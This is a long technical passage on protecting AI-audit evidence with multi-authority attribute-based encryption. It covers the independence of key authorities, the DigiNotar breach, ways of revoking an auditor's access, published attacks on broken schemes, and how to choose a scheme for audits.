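A developer could issue its own key for an attribute such as "audit 14: approved by developer". It knows best who has signed its contracts and confidentiality agreements. If it makes every policy require this attribute in addition to the others, it can veto any reader, and corrupt outside authorities can't open stored copies of the files without its help.

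However, the developer's key adds no protection for the evidence the developer already holds. A thief who breaks into the company, or a disloyal employee, can take the original files without decrypting anything. The developer's veto also removes the scheme's main attraction for audits, which is that investigators appointed later could open the evidence without the developer's permission.

Developers might use such a veto to bargain over what auditors publish, withholding a required key until the auditor accepts their terms. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control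 over publication because they worried about trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

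An outside authority could better handle some of their worries. For example, the parties have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A registrar could check this and issue a monthly key for "embedded at one developer only", so the developer would not need a veto to enforce the rule.

### How several authorities can fail together

Two authorities with different names and staff may still answer to the same person. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the official who licenses auditors, and CAISSI is also in the Commerce Department. If one issued keys for "accredited" and the other for "expertise: biosecurity", a policy that required both would rely on two authorities under the same Cabinet member. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, which would make states less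 likely to set up rival accreditors.

Reports from this year suggest that one White House office, that of the National Cyber Director, affected what institutes in two countries could publish or test. The director was reportedly among the officials who told CAISSI to stop publishing, and is one of the two advisers to whom its staff would report. The office also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. An order to issue keys would go further, and a court might block it, but the authorities would have to resist it.

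Common funders can have a similar effect without giving an order. A registry that relied on the same donors as the auditors it judged might find it hard to refuse them keys. One that relied on developers for money might instead refuse keys to auditors known for harsh reports. Commercial ties can also overlap. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic, so it has business reasons to please both.

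An authority's suppliers can also weaken its independence, and they are easier to overlook. Three authorities might rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Amazon and Google also develop their own AI models. An accreditation body that kept its master key on Google's servers might be trusting Google with the means to open rival developers' files. It could instead keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it. But if every authority bought the same device, one flaw could expose all their keys. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used Infineon software library for security chips had generated keys that attackers could break. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards as a result, and the flaw also affected cards in other countries.

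A developer could work out how many separate authorities protect a file by listing who appoints each authority's head, who funds it, which courts can give it orders and who makes its key-management system. Where the answers match, the developer should probably count the authorities as one.

### Authorities in different countries

Suppose a British body issues "accredited", an American agency issues "cleared" and a Dutch registry issues "independent". No single government could then order all three to issue the keys an outsider would need to read File 1. The protection is weaker if the governments are close allies and agree to help one another, or if the British and Dutch bodies use American cloud companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel those companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad.

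This arrangement also gives each of the three governments a veto. If the American agency stopped issuing clearances to auditors of a certain company, nobody new could read File 1, even if the British and Dutch bodies approved. The US government's reported request about British testing makes this plausible. Even without a deliberate veto, an auditor has to wait for the slowest of the three. This delay matters because the US framework gives the government at most 30 days with a model before release, and clearances often take months.

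The FRONTIER Act would require developers to give a licensed auditor "timely access" to unredacted records, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that encrypted the records under a policy requiring a key from a slow foreign authority might break this rule, even if it had acted in good faith.

A better policy might accept accreditation from any two of a British, an American and a European body. No government acting alone could then let an outsider in or keep everyone out. But auditors would have to apply to at least two bodies, and developers would have to check that "accredited" meant roughly the same thing in each place. A two-body rule would be difficult to apply to security clearances, because governments rarely clear foreign nationals.

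Foreign authorities can't help if the evidence never reaches them. In September, the White House reportedly made its request to the developers, so AISI could have held every key and still had no files to decrypt. Foreign authorities would help more with files the developer had already encrypted and stored abroad.

### The DigiNotar breach

The best-known failure of an issuer is that of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular site, and browsers use it to recognise the genuine site. DigiNotar was one of many issuers whose signatures browsers accepted. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into its systems and made at least 531 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google address. Someone then used that certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran,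 where about 300,000 IP addresses were probably exposed.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it had found, but it missed the Google one and didn't warn the public. That certificate came to light in late August because Google had built a list of its sites' proper issuers into Chrome. A user in Iran saw Chrome's warning and asked about it on a Google forum. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that DigiNotar's certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single stolen login could open them all. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

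One dishonest issuer was enough because browsers accepted a site's certificate from any issuer on their list. In effect, their policy was "issuer 1 OR issuer 2 OR issuer 3", and so on through the list. An AND policy like File 1's would have stopped an attacker who had broken into only one issuer.

AND policies do worse when an issuer disappears. Websites that had used DigiNotar, including some of the Dutch government's, could buy new certificates elsewhere. If the accreditation body went bankrupt and destroyed its master key, auditors who already had "accredited" keys could still open File 1, but nobody could issue new ones that worked for it.

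Forged attribute keys would also be harder to notice. An attacker has to show a false certificate to the victim's browser, which gave Chrome the chance to spot the DigiNotar forgery, but a forged attribute key never has to leave the attacker's computer. Web companies responded to DigiNotar and similar failures with public logs of certificates, but an attacker who has stolen a master key has no need to log the keys they make. Browser makers could also issue a software update to stop trusting DigiNotar, whereas a forged attribute key keeps opening old files.

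## Can an auditor's access be withdrawn?

An attribute key is a short string of numbers on an auditor's computer, and no authority can delete it from there. If the clearance office withdraws Ann's clearance, she still has a "cleared" key that works. This would cause the lingering access that Hurel and colleagues warn about. Revocation (withdrawing an auditor's ability to decrypt) therefore has to change something else, such as the files, the other auditors' keys or the decryption steps.

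A developer can fairly easily keep an auditor out of files it has yet to encrypt. It can also keep the auditor out of stored files they haven't opened yet, but only if everyone with a copy cooperates. Encryption cannot undo what the auditor has already read.

*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (Murshid, Sarkar and Mandal, 2026) explains that people can copy ordinary digital data without limit, so nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. Its scheme gets round this by encrypting data into quantum states, which nobody can copy. The recipient can either decrypt the message or destroy it and produce a certificate proving its destruction, so the scheme only helps with files that the recipient chose not to read.

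Revocation is also harder here than in ordinary public-key encryption, where each key pair belongs to one person. As Venema and colleagues point out, several people may hold keys for the same attribute. If the clearance office replaced its public key to revoke Ann's access, it would also lock every other cleared auditor out of new files until it issued them new keys.

### Attributes with dates

The simplest method puts a date in the attribute. The authorities divide the calendar into fixed periods called epochs, and the clearance office issues keys for "cleared, epoch 14" instead of "cleared". When epoch 15 begins, it sends a new key to each auditor who is still cleared. The developer encrypts each new file under the current epoch's attributes. To revoke Ann's access, the office doesn't send her the next key.

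In Rouselakis and Waters's scheme, any text can be an attribute, so the office doesn't need to publish a new public key for each epoch. Every authority has to be available once per epoch, but none has to be online when an auditor opens a file. The developer has to trust the authorities to stop renewing keys when they should, and must date its files correctly.

Suppose epochs last 30 days and the clearance office dismisses Ann on day 3. Ann's keys for that epoch still work, so she can read new files for up to 27 more days. If the developer also accepts keys from the previous epoch, in case honest auditors get their renewals late, Ann can read new files for up to 57 more days.

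If fifty auditors have three attributes each, the authorities must issue 150 keys per 30-day epoch. Daily epochs would cut Ann's extra access to less than a day but raise the total to 4,500 keys every 30 days. A computer can easily make that many, but each authority would need its master key every day. It couldn't lock the key in a safe between monthly sessions, so a thief would have more chances to steal it.

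Short epochs also make it easier to disrupt an audit. Venema and colleagues note that an attacker may find it easier to knock an authority offline than to steal its master key. If keys have no dates, an outage delays only people waiting for their first key, but with daily epochs it would lock every auditor out of the next day's files that require that authority's attribute. An authority that wanted to obstruct an audit could cause the same lockout by not renewing keys.

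Dates don't end an auditor's access to files the developer has already encrypted. Ann's keys for epoch 14 will keep opening files from epoch 14 until someone re-encrypts those files and destroys the old copies. An auditor who starts in epoch 20 can't open them without a backdated key, so the authorities would have to decide how far back each new auditor's access should go.

### Lists of revoked auditors

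A developer can block an auditor, Ann, from reading the next file it encrypts by excluding her in the file's policy, as in "accredited AND cleared AND NOT Ann". One of the authorities publishes a list of revoked auditors, and the developer fetches the latest version each time it encrypts a file. Each auditor's key includes their identity, and decryption fails for anyone on the list. The other auditors keep their existing keys. The developer has to trust whoever publishes the list. It also has to trust whoever issues the identity keys, because a corrupt issuer could give Ann a key with a different name on it.

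Lewko and Waters's scheme doesn't support NOT, so this method needs a scheme like Ambrona and Gay's, which lets each authority give each auditor only one key. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things*, object that a long list makes encrypted files much larger and slower to process. They also warn that the list could reveal private information about the people on it. With 50 auditors, the list would be short, but anyone who saw the policy would learn that Ann had lost her access.

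Dates can keep the list even shorter. In a system with 30-day epochs, the developer has to name only the auditors dismissed during the current epoch, because those dismissed earlier have no current keys. Ann would be on the list only from day 3 to day 30. This closes the 27-day gap without daily keys, but combining dates with NOT brings back the problem of auditors mixing keys from different months. The authority that issues identity keys could avoid this by leaving dates out of them, so that only ordinary attributes such as "cleared" carry dates.

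### Key updates for everyone else

An authority can also publish one message that renews every auditor's key except Ann's. *Dynamic Credentials and Ciphertext Delegation for Attribute-Based Encryption* (Sahai, Seyalioglu and Waters, 2012) splits each key into two halves, both required for decryption. The auditor receives the long-term half once, and the authority broadcasts the update half in every period.

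To keep the broadcast short, the authority arranges the auditors in a tree. With eight auditors, the tree has one group of eight, two groups of four, four pairs and eight individuals. Each auditor gets a long-term half for every group they belong to. Auditor 3, for example, gets one each for the whole group, auditors 1 to 4, the pair 3 and 4, and auditor 3 alone. If nobody has lost access, the authority broadcasts a single update half, for the group of eight. To revoke auditor 3, it instead broadcasts three update halves, for the groups that together include everyone except auditor 3: auditors 5 to 8, the pair 1 and 2, and auditor 4 alone.

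A long-term half and an update half add up to the master secret only if they are for the same group. Suppose the master secret is 20, and the authority has given auditors 1 and 2 the random number 6 as a pair. Their long-term halves then contain 6, and their update half contains 14. If the number for the group of auditors 1 to 4 is 8, auditor 3 could try adding 8 to the broadcast 14, but that gives 22 and decryption fails. The authority can therefore make the update public. The real scheme hides these numbers in exponents.

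Fifty auditors fit in a tree with 64 places, where each update that excludes one auditor takes six update halves. Over 30 days of daily updates, three authorities would publish a total of 540 halves if one auditor had lost access, or 90 if none had. Issuing dated keys instead would take 4,500 keys. The authorities still have to use their master keys every day, and each auditor has to fetch the updates. Sahai and colleagues designed the method for a single authority. In a multi-authority system, each authority would have to run its own version, and someone would have to prove the combination secure. *Survey on Revocation in Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption* describes user revocation in decentralised systems as hard to achieve and computationally demanding.

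### Re-encrypting stored files

None of these methods protects old files. Sahai and colleagues give the example of a dismissed employee who has kept a key and breaks into the company's database to read files he was once allowed to open. The company could decrypt and re-encrypt everything each time someone left, but it would have to use secret keys in the part of the system most exposed to attack. Sahai and colleagues show how a storage server can instead update the files using only public information.

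Each file is marked with the number of a period, and an auditor's update for one period opens files marked with that period or any earlier one. When period 4 begins, the server turns every file marked 3 into one marked 4 and deletes the old version, which it can do without a list of who has lost access. To withdraw Ann's access, the authority broadcasts the update for period 4 to everyone except her. Her last update was for period 3, so she can't open any of the updated files.

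The server could store a separate encrypted copy for every future period and delete one copy each time a period ended, but eleven years of daily periods would take about 4,000 copies. Sahai and colleagues use a second tree to reduce this to at most 12 pieces per file. If there are eight periods, a file in period 1 has a single piece that works for all eight. In period 2, the server replaces it with three narrower pieces, for period 2, periods 3 to 4 and periods 5 to 8. The server can make a narrower piece from a broader one by removing attributes and adding fresh randomness, but nobody can turn a narrow piece back into a broad one.

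A server could do something similar to a file encrypted with Lewko and Waters's scheme. In the earlier example, the "accredited" share was 11 and the "cleared" share was −4, so the secret was 7. To add the condition "AND cleared, epoch 15", the server picks a random number, say 6, adds it to the "accredited" share and creates a new row with a share of −6. The shares are now 17, −4 and −6, which still add up to 7. An auditor without the new key can combine only the first two, which gives 13. The server does the same with the blinding shares and adds fresh randomness to every row. It works entirely in the exponents, so it never learns the 11 or the 7.

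Repeating this every month would add twelve conditions to the policy in a year, and auditors would need a key for each one. Sahai and colleagues' tree of periods avoids this growth.

Re-encryption also has a limit because files are encrypted in two layers. The server changes the outer layer, which protects the file key, but the file key stays the same. Before losing access, Ann could have saved the file keys for 1,300 transcripts in about 42 kilobytes. She could later read the transcripts if she obtained the encrypted files, even if the server had updated the outer layer many times. To prevent this, someone who can read the files has to encrypt them again with new file keys. In an audit, the developer still has the originals and could do this.

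Ann's old keys still open any old copy that survives. Keeping extra copies makes it harder to suppress evidence, but it also makes it harder to withdraw access. If the developer had left copies with a regulator, a university and a storage company, all three would have to replace them and delete the old ones to revoke Ann's access. If one of them kept an old version and gave it to Ann, she could read it, and the others might never find out.

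A dishonest server can also gain from working with revoked users. *Ciphertext Outdate Attacks on the Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption Scheme with Time Encodings* (2018) shows that in a scheme by Xu and colleagues, the server could read stored files by collecting credentials that revoked users no longer needed. DAC-MACS, a multi-authority scheme with revocation, also turned out to be breakable.

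Sahai and colleagues assume that the dismissed employee had opened only the files he needed, perhaps because the company kept access logs. This assumption may not hold for AI audits. The investigators at OpenAI used AI agents to read most of their transcripts, and an auditor who did the same elsewhere might decrypt a whole collection on the first day, leaving no unopened files to protect.

### Decryption that needs a server's help

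Access to old files can end immediately if auditors can't decrypt anything without a server's help. *Toward Secure and Auditable Data Sharing* (Tian, Fan and Zhang, 2026) calls this server a "regulator node". The user picks a secret number *k* and gets attribute keys that work only with *k*. The regulator node uses these keys to do most of the decryption, and the user finishes it with *k*. For example, if the exponent that hides the file key is 12 and *k* is 4, the node produces a result with the exponent 3, and the user raises that result to the power of 4 to get the exponent 12. The node can't read the file because it doesn't have *k*.

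An authority revokes an attribute by changing the user's key, and nobody has to re-encrypt any files. The system also records each decryption, which ordinary attribute-based encryption can't do. This would suit developers who want to know who has opened which files.

If decryption relies on a server, nobody can read the data when the server is down, and whoever runs it can block an audit. Venema and colleagues warn that this may undermine one of the main advantages of attribute-based encryption, which is that readers don't depend on anyone else being available. If the developer ran the server, it would regain the veto that MA-ABE is supposed to remove.

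The operator could also defeat a revocation by continuing to use Ann's old key on her behalf, or by giving her the key to do both steps herself. *LUAR*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, uses SGX, a protected area in some Intel processors, to help with revocation. Protected hardware could make it harder for an operator to cheat, but the parties would then have to trust the chip.

The table compares the five methods.

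| Method | Who has to act | New files | Unopened stored files | How a dishonest server could help a revoked auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated attributes | Each authority, every epoch | Blocked from the next epoch | Still readable | Supply old files, which old keys open anyway |
| Revocation list | List publisher and developer | Blocked from the next file | Still readable | Same |
| Key updates | Authorities and remaining auditors, every period | Blocked from the next period | Still readable | Same |
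| Server re-encryption, with key updates | Every server with a copy, as well as the authorities | Blocked from the next period | Blocked once all old copies are gone | Keep an old copy |
| Server-aided decryption | Server, at every reading | Blocked at once | Blocked at once | Continue to decrypt for the auditor |

### The policy decides who can revoke

Suppose all three authorities use dated attributes. File 1 requires "accredited", "cleared" and "independent", so any one honest authority can keep Ann out of new files like it by not renewing her key. File 2 accepts any two of the three, so if Ann has all three, two authorities have to stop renewing her keys before she loses access. If the clearance office alone learned that Ann was a spy, it could keep her out of new biology transcripts but not new agent logs. It also couldn't block her access to summary scores like those in File 3, because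 only the accreditation body controls that access.

Every way of satisfying the policy needs to include a date. If a developer adds "OR 'audit 14: lead'" without a date, a dismissed lead auditor can read new files for as long as the developer uses that policy, even if every other attribute in it expires daily.

A corrupt authority can undo its own revocation by making Ann a new key. If the clearance office alone had stopped renewing Ann's keys, she would have a 5% chance of regaining access to File 1, which is the chance assumed earlier that an authority is corrupt. If the other two authorities had also stopped, all three would have to be corrupt, and the chance would fall to 0.0125%. The authorities should therefore probably tell one another when they dismiss someone for misconduct.

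But if the other authorities automatically revoked their attributes too, any one authority could shut an auditor out of every file, including those that don't require its attribute. File 2 accepts any two attributes, but that would no longer protect an auditor's access from a single authority's decision. The authorities could reduce this risk by checking the reasons for a revocation before following it, though this would cause some delay.

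### Revoking an authority

An authority may also need replacing, for example if someone steals its master key. Datta and colleagues proved that Lewko and Waters's scheme stays secure when authorities become corrupt while it is running, but anyone who steals the accreditation body's master key can still open File 3 with that key alone.

Replacing the accreditation body's key would take several steps:

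1. The accreditation body, or a successor, creates a new master key and publishes the matching public key.
2. Developers confirm that the new public key is genuine and stop using the old one.
3. The new authority checks who is really accredited and issues new attribute keys to them. With 50 accredited auditors, this means 50 keys.
4. Developers re-encrypt every file whose policy mentions "accredited", with new file keys in case the thief has already recovered the old ones.
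5. Everyone who stores these files destroys the old copies.

The other authorities don't have to do anything, because their keys are independent.

The developer should start with files like File 3, which the stolen key can open on its own. File 2 comes next, because the thief needs one more attribute to open it, and then File 1, which requires two. If someone already has the "cleared" and "independent" keys, File 1 is just as urgent as File 3.

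If the developer was slow or unwilling, a storage server could split the "accredited" share in two, so that readers needed keys from both the old authority and the new one. This would shut out the thief, who would not have the new key. But auditors accredited later would still need a key from the old authority, which might no longer exist to issue one. Only the developer, or someone else who can read the file, can remove the old requirement.

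Dated attributes don't protect against a stolen master key, because the thief can make a key for any epoch, past or future, until developers stop using the matching public key. An authority could limit the damage by creating a new master key each year and destroying the old one, so that a later thief could not forge keys for earlier years. But then nobody could issue keys for those years to new auditors either.

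### Revocation in recent schemes

In Li and colleagues' 2025 scheme, the data owner adds a condition to a stored file by sending the server a short instruction. To do this, the owner has to keep some of the random numbers it used to first encrypt the file. Readers can check that the server hasn't damaged the contents, but not that it has deleted the original version. Li and colleagues assume that the server never gives that version to revoked users. They also rely on one fully trusted authority to issue all the keys.

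*Revocable and Traceable Decentralized ABE for P2P Networks* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each key and file a version number. When a user loses an attribute, the authorities publish an update value, which the remaining users apply to their keys and the data owner applies to the files. In laptop tests with 500 users, updating the keys took less than 0.003 seconds and updating the encrypted data took 1.4 seconds. Updated keys don't open old versions of files, so honest auditors would lose access to any file the owner failed to update.

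The update value is the same for everyone, unlike the matching halves in Sahai and colleagues' method. A revoked auditor who got the value from a former colleague could apparently use it to update an old key. In the paper's security game, the attacker receives the update value but may not hold an updated key for the revoked attribute, so the proof does not cover this attack.

| Scheme | How it revokes access | Who could open every file | What could defeat a revocation |
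|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Server adds a condition to the file | The single authority | Server gives out the original file |
| *Revocable and Traceable Decentralized ABE for P2P Networks* | Authorities change the version of keys and files | Enough authorities to rebuild the shared master key | A remaining user passes on the update value |
| Tian and colleagues | Authority changes the user's key | The central authority | Regulator node keeps using the old key |

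The third column shows the most serious problem for audits. Two of these schemes have several authorities, but neither gives each authority independent control of its own attribute. In Tian and colleagues' scheme, a central authority chooses the master secret. In the version-number scheme, the authorities hold shares of one master key. A large enough group of them can open any file, whatever its policy requires, so an honest clearance office could not protect File 1 from that group.

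*Traceable and revocable multi-authority ABE supporting decryption outsourcing and policy update* (2026) looks closer to what an audit would need. AlphaGalileo, a research news service, reports that a team led by Yanqing Yao published it in April and that it combines several authorities with revocation of single attributes, policy updates and a way to trace malicious users. The team analysed its static security, its resistance to collusion and its forward security, meaning that revoked users can't read later files. But static security assumes that the attacker makes every choice at the start, which doesn't fit an auditor who turns dishonest after a dismissal.

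Other researchers are working on revocation for registered attribute-based encryption, in which users create their own keys and a curator who holds no secrets combines their public keys. Murshid and colleagues credit *Key Revocation in Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (2025) with the first formal analysis of the problem. *Revocable Registered Attribute-Based Encryption With User Deregistration* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then added ways to remove someone's access to a single file or to remove a user permanently.

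Most of these schemes aim to make revocation efficient for large numbers of users or for small devices. An audit system with 50 auditors needs neither, so it could use Rouselakis and Waters's scheme with weekly dated attributes. This would require issuing about 640 keys every 30 days and would leave a dismissed auditor with less than a week of access to new files. The developer could re-encrypt stored files from its own originals when a dismissal was serious enough to justify tracking down the old copies.

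## Which schemes have been broken, and which are fit for use?

Schemes that add features such as revocation to multi-authority encryption have a poor security record. Venema and Alpár (2021), in *A Bunch of Broken Schemes*, broke eleven attribute-based schemes, nine of them multi-authority. One was DAC-MACS, the revocable scheme from the previous section, which appeared in a well-regarded security journal in 2013 and which many later papers cite. Its flaw went unreported for about seven years, until Venema and Alpár first posted their results in April 2020. They concluded that designers make mistakes when they turn single-authority schemes into multi-authority ones.

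### Looking for attacks with linear algebra

An attacker starts with group elements from keys, public keys and encrypted files, and can multiply or pair them. Venema and Alpár's method lists everything the attacker can make this way and checks whether some weighted sum leaves only the number that masks the file key. The same kind of check determines whether a set of attributes satisfies a policy.

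*ACABELLA*, a later paper by de la Piedra, Venema and Alpár, expresses the question as a matrix. Suppose a user's key encodes α + rb, where α is the master secret and rb is a random term that disguises it. With one column for α and one for rb, the key is the row (1, 1). The attacker wants α alone, which is the row (1, 0), but that is not a multiple of (1, 1). If the attacker can also get rb alone, the row (0, 1), they can subtract it from (1, 1) to get (1, 0) and open every file.

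Linear algebra can also prove that no such combination exists. The proof is a list of weights that gives zero for every row the attacker has and a nonzero value for the target. In this example the weights (1, −1) work, because the key gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 and the target gives 1. Anyone can check this by hand without trusting the software that found the weights. The free ACABELLA tool usually finds such a proof within seconds, and if it finds none, it searches for an attack.

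The tool can also model a corrupt authority by giving the attacker the numbers that authority knows. But it covers only attacks that use the group's ordinary operations, so it would not detect a weak elliptic curve or software that leaks keys.

### A mistake in dividing one authority's work

*Collusion Attacks on Decentralized Attributed-Based Encryption* (Meamari, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks in which an authority and a user work together. One target is a scheme by Wang and colleagues, in which a key authority and a cloud provider make keys jointly so that neither can open files alone.

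Wang and colleagues adapted a single-authority scheme in which each user's key contains g^(α + βr). The term βr hides the master secret α from the user, and the authority knows α, β and r. To divide the authority's work, they split α into α₁, held by the key authority, and α₂, held by the cloud provider. The user's key became g^(α₁ + α₂ + βr). But they left both β and r with the key authority, so βr hides nothing from it.

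Suppose α₁ is 5, α₂ is 9, β is 3 and r is 4. The user's key then contains g^26. If the user gives the key to the key authority, the authority can calculate 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 and divide g^26 by g^17 to get g^9. In practice α₂ is too large to recover from g^α₂, but the authority can use g^α₂ itself to make keys for anyone, with any attributes, without the cloud provider. If an accreditation body held the key authority's position in an audit system, it could open every developer's files with the help of just one auditor.

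Meamari and colleagues report six vulnerable schemes in their abstract and four in their conclusion. They analyse four in detail, and two more generate keys in the same way as one of those four.

They also propose a repair for Hur and colleagues' scheme, but support it with a brief argument instead of a full proof. The repair also appears to be flawed. Each user's key contains a value r that is meant to stop it from being combined with other users' keys. The key generation centre learns x = (α₁ + α₂ + r)/β for each user and also knows β, so it can subtract one user's x from another's and multiply by β to get the difference between their r values. If Ann's r is 4 and Ben's is 9, the difference is 5. The centre can then multiply the main part of Ann's "accredited" key by g^5 so that it works with Ben's "cleared" key.

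Lewko and Waters's scheme avoids the mistake in Wang and colleagues' design because its authorities don't share a master secret.

### Attacks that need no corrupt authority

A scheme that fails when one authority is corrupt may still work while they all behave honestly, but it defeats the purpose of having several. Attacks by ordinary users are more serious because they make a scheme useless even when every authority is honest.

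De la Piedra and Venema demonstrated attacks of both kinds in *Practical attacks against attribute-based encryption*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in November 2021. They ran the attacks against code in Charm, an open-source library of cryptographic schemes. The table combines their three attacks with those of Meamari and colleagues.

| Scheme | Who has to take part | What they gain |
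|---|---|---|
| DAC-MACS | One ordinary user | Files whose policy the user doesn't satisfy |
| YCT14 | Two ordinary users | A decryption key they should not have |
| YJ14 | One corrupt authority | Files that should stay closed |
| Wang and colleagues; two schemes by Hur and colleagues | One user and one particular authority | The power to make keys without the other authorities |
| Lin and colleagues | One user, the key authority and the decryption server | The same power |

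If an audit used DAC-MACS, an auditor could read forbidden files without theft or bribery. YCT14, a single-authority scheme meant for small connected devices, saves computing time by using elliptic curves without pairings. But de la Piedra and Venema say experts generally accept that no secure attribute-based scheme can rely on ordinary elliptic-curve assumptions alone. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of a scheme advertised as fast because it avoids pairings, unless it uses a different kind of mathematics, such as lattices.

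These flaws came from the published mathematics, not from Charm's programmers, so even a perfect implementation would contain them, and the remedy is to replace the scheme. De la Piedra and Venema obtained entries for the flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Rouselakis and Waters also tested their scheme in Charm. Because Charm is a tool for building prototypes quickly, a scheme's inclusion in it is not evidence that the scheme is secure.

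DAC-MACS and YJ14 both offered revocation, and features like this give designers more ways to make mistakes. Revocation adds update values and new versions of keys, which attackers may see. Tracing dishonest users adds identifying information to keys, which could also disrupt how random terms cancel. A proof for the basic scheme doesn't cover these additions.

### When the proof is wrong

Published proofs can also contain errors. In 2017, Ambrona, Barthe, Gay and Wee produced a framework and a tool for checking attribute-based schemes automatically. They claimed to prove, in effect, that if no single user could break a scheme, no group of users could either. Riepel and Wee later found a flaw in the proof, and de la Piedra and colleagues then showed that the theorem was false by breaking one of the schemes from the 2017 paper.

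Their attack needs two users and a policy that requires two attributes. Suppose the policy is "accredited AND cleared", with the same shares as before, 11 and −4. The blinding terms in Lewko and Waters's scheme would stop Ann and Ben from combining their results, but in the broken scheme each user's random number cancels within that user's own calculation. Ann is left with 11α and Ben with −4α, which add up to 7α, the number that masks the file key. The 2017 tool missed the attack because it had tested the scheme against only one user at a time.

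### What to ask before choosing a scheme

A body setting up an audit system would probably not have the expertise to check a proof itself. It could still rule out many poor schemes by asking the designers or supplier five questions:

1. What can the attacker do in the proof? The proof should cover collusion by any number of users. Ideally it should also cover attackers who alter an encrypted file and watch what happens when an auditor's software tries to open it. Lewko and Waters's security game does not include this, but standard conversions can add the protection.
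2. Which authorities may be corrupt, and when? The best answer is any of them, at any time, as long as those that remain honest still control something the policy requires.
3. Which mathematical problem does the proof assume is hard? An old, widely studied problem is better than one the designers invented for the scheme.
4. Has anyone else checked the proof? The number of citations is a poor substitute, as DAC-MACS shows. The survey by Venema and colleagues is a useful starting point because it covers more than fifty schemes and leaves out those that were broken or lacked a proper security analysis.
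5. Who maintains the code? Someone has to fix faults, keep the elliptic curve up to date and tell users about new attacks.

A scheme could pass all five and still be wrong for audits, for example if its policies don't allow the rules the developer needs.

### Four credible schemes

The table compares four multi-authority schemes whose proofs allow for corrupt authorities. Its last column gives the number of pairings an auditor must compute to open File 1, which requires three attributes.

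| Scheme | When the attacker must choose which authorities to corrupt | Assumptions | Can a policy repeat an attribute? | Pairings for File 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewko and Waters, 2011 | At the start | Specific to composite-order groups | No | 6, in a much slower group |
| Rouselakis and Waters, 2015 | At the start, along with every other choice | q-type | Yes | 9 |
| Datta, Komargodski and Waters, 2023 | At any time | Standard | No | 36 |
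| Datta, Tomida and Vanjani, 2025 | At any time | Standard | In one version | 18 |

The last two rows describe the versions in prime-order groups. All four schemes use pairings, so a large enough quantum computer could break any of them.

Compared with the 2023 scheme, the 2025 scheme makes encrypted files 33% smaller and users' keys 66% smaller, and needs half as many pairings to decrypt. These figures exclude the evidence itself, which takes the same space under either scheme. Datta and colleagues derive the savings by counting group elements and operations. Encryption also takes less computation. For File 1, the developer would perform 43 exponentiations instead of 108 and no pairings instead of three. Decryption needs some extra exponentiations, which offset a little of the saving from using fewer pairings.

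On BLS12-381, a widely used pairing curve, the encrypted file key for File 1 would be about 1.2 kilobytes under the 2025 scheme and 1.7 kilobytes under the 2023 scheme. For 1,300 transcripts, the difference is about three quarters of a megabyte. If a pairing takes about one millisecond on a laptop, an auditor could recover all 1,300 file keys in roughly 25 seconds with the 2025 scheme and 50 seconds with the 2023 scheme. Neither difference matters much for an audit. A better reason to prefer the 2025 scheme is its simpler proof, which reviewers are more likely to check properly.

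Its main drawback for audits is that each authority must fix the number of its attributes in advance, while Rouselakis and Waters's scheme accepts any text as an attribute. Weekly dated attributes would still be possible, because a clearance office could publish ten years of public keys for "cleared" on the first day, about 520 keys of 288 bytes each, or 150 kilobytes in all. It could do the same for numbered audits that nobody has planned yet. Ambrona and Gay's scheme doesn't limit the number of attributes and needs no trusted setup, but its proof covers only selective security.

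For a trial, Rouselakis and Waters's scheme seems the best choice because it is flexible and fairly simple, and other cryptographers have examined it for more than a decade without reporting an attack. For a permanent system, the 2025 scheme has the stronger guarantee, but it is only about a year old, so whoever adopts it should first pay for an independent review.

### Measured running times

Published timings don't reliably show which scheme is faster. De la Piedra, Venema and Alpár (2022), in *ABE Squared*, warn that many earlier comparisons used poorly optimised code or elliptic curves that are no longer secure enough. A fast scheme can easily take longer to run than a slow one if its code is less well optimised.

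The best measurements from a system in real use come from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which uses a single-authority scheme. *Portunus* (Ladd, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for this scheme on an Apple M1 computer with 50 attributes in both the policy and the user's key, far more than Cloudflare's system or an audit would normally need. RSA-2048 is a common form of ordinary public-key encryption.

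| Operation | Cloudflare's scheme | RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a user's key | 701 ms | 180 ms |
| Encrypt a 23-byte message | 364 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Decrypt it | 30 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Size of the encrypted message | 19,475 bytes | 233 bytes |

Even at this speed, a developer could encrypt the file keys for 1,300 transcripts in eight minutes, and an auditor could recover them all in 40 seconds. The comparison with RSA is also somewhat unfair, because the RSA message has only one possible reader.

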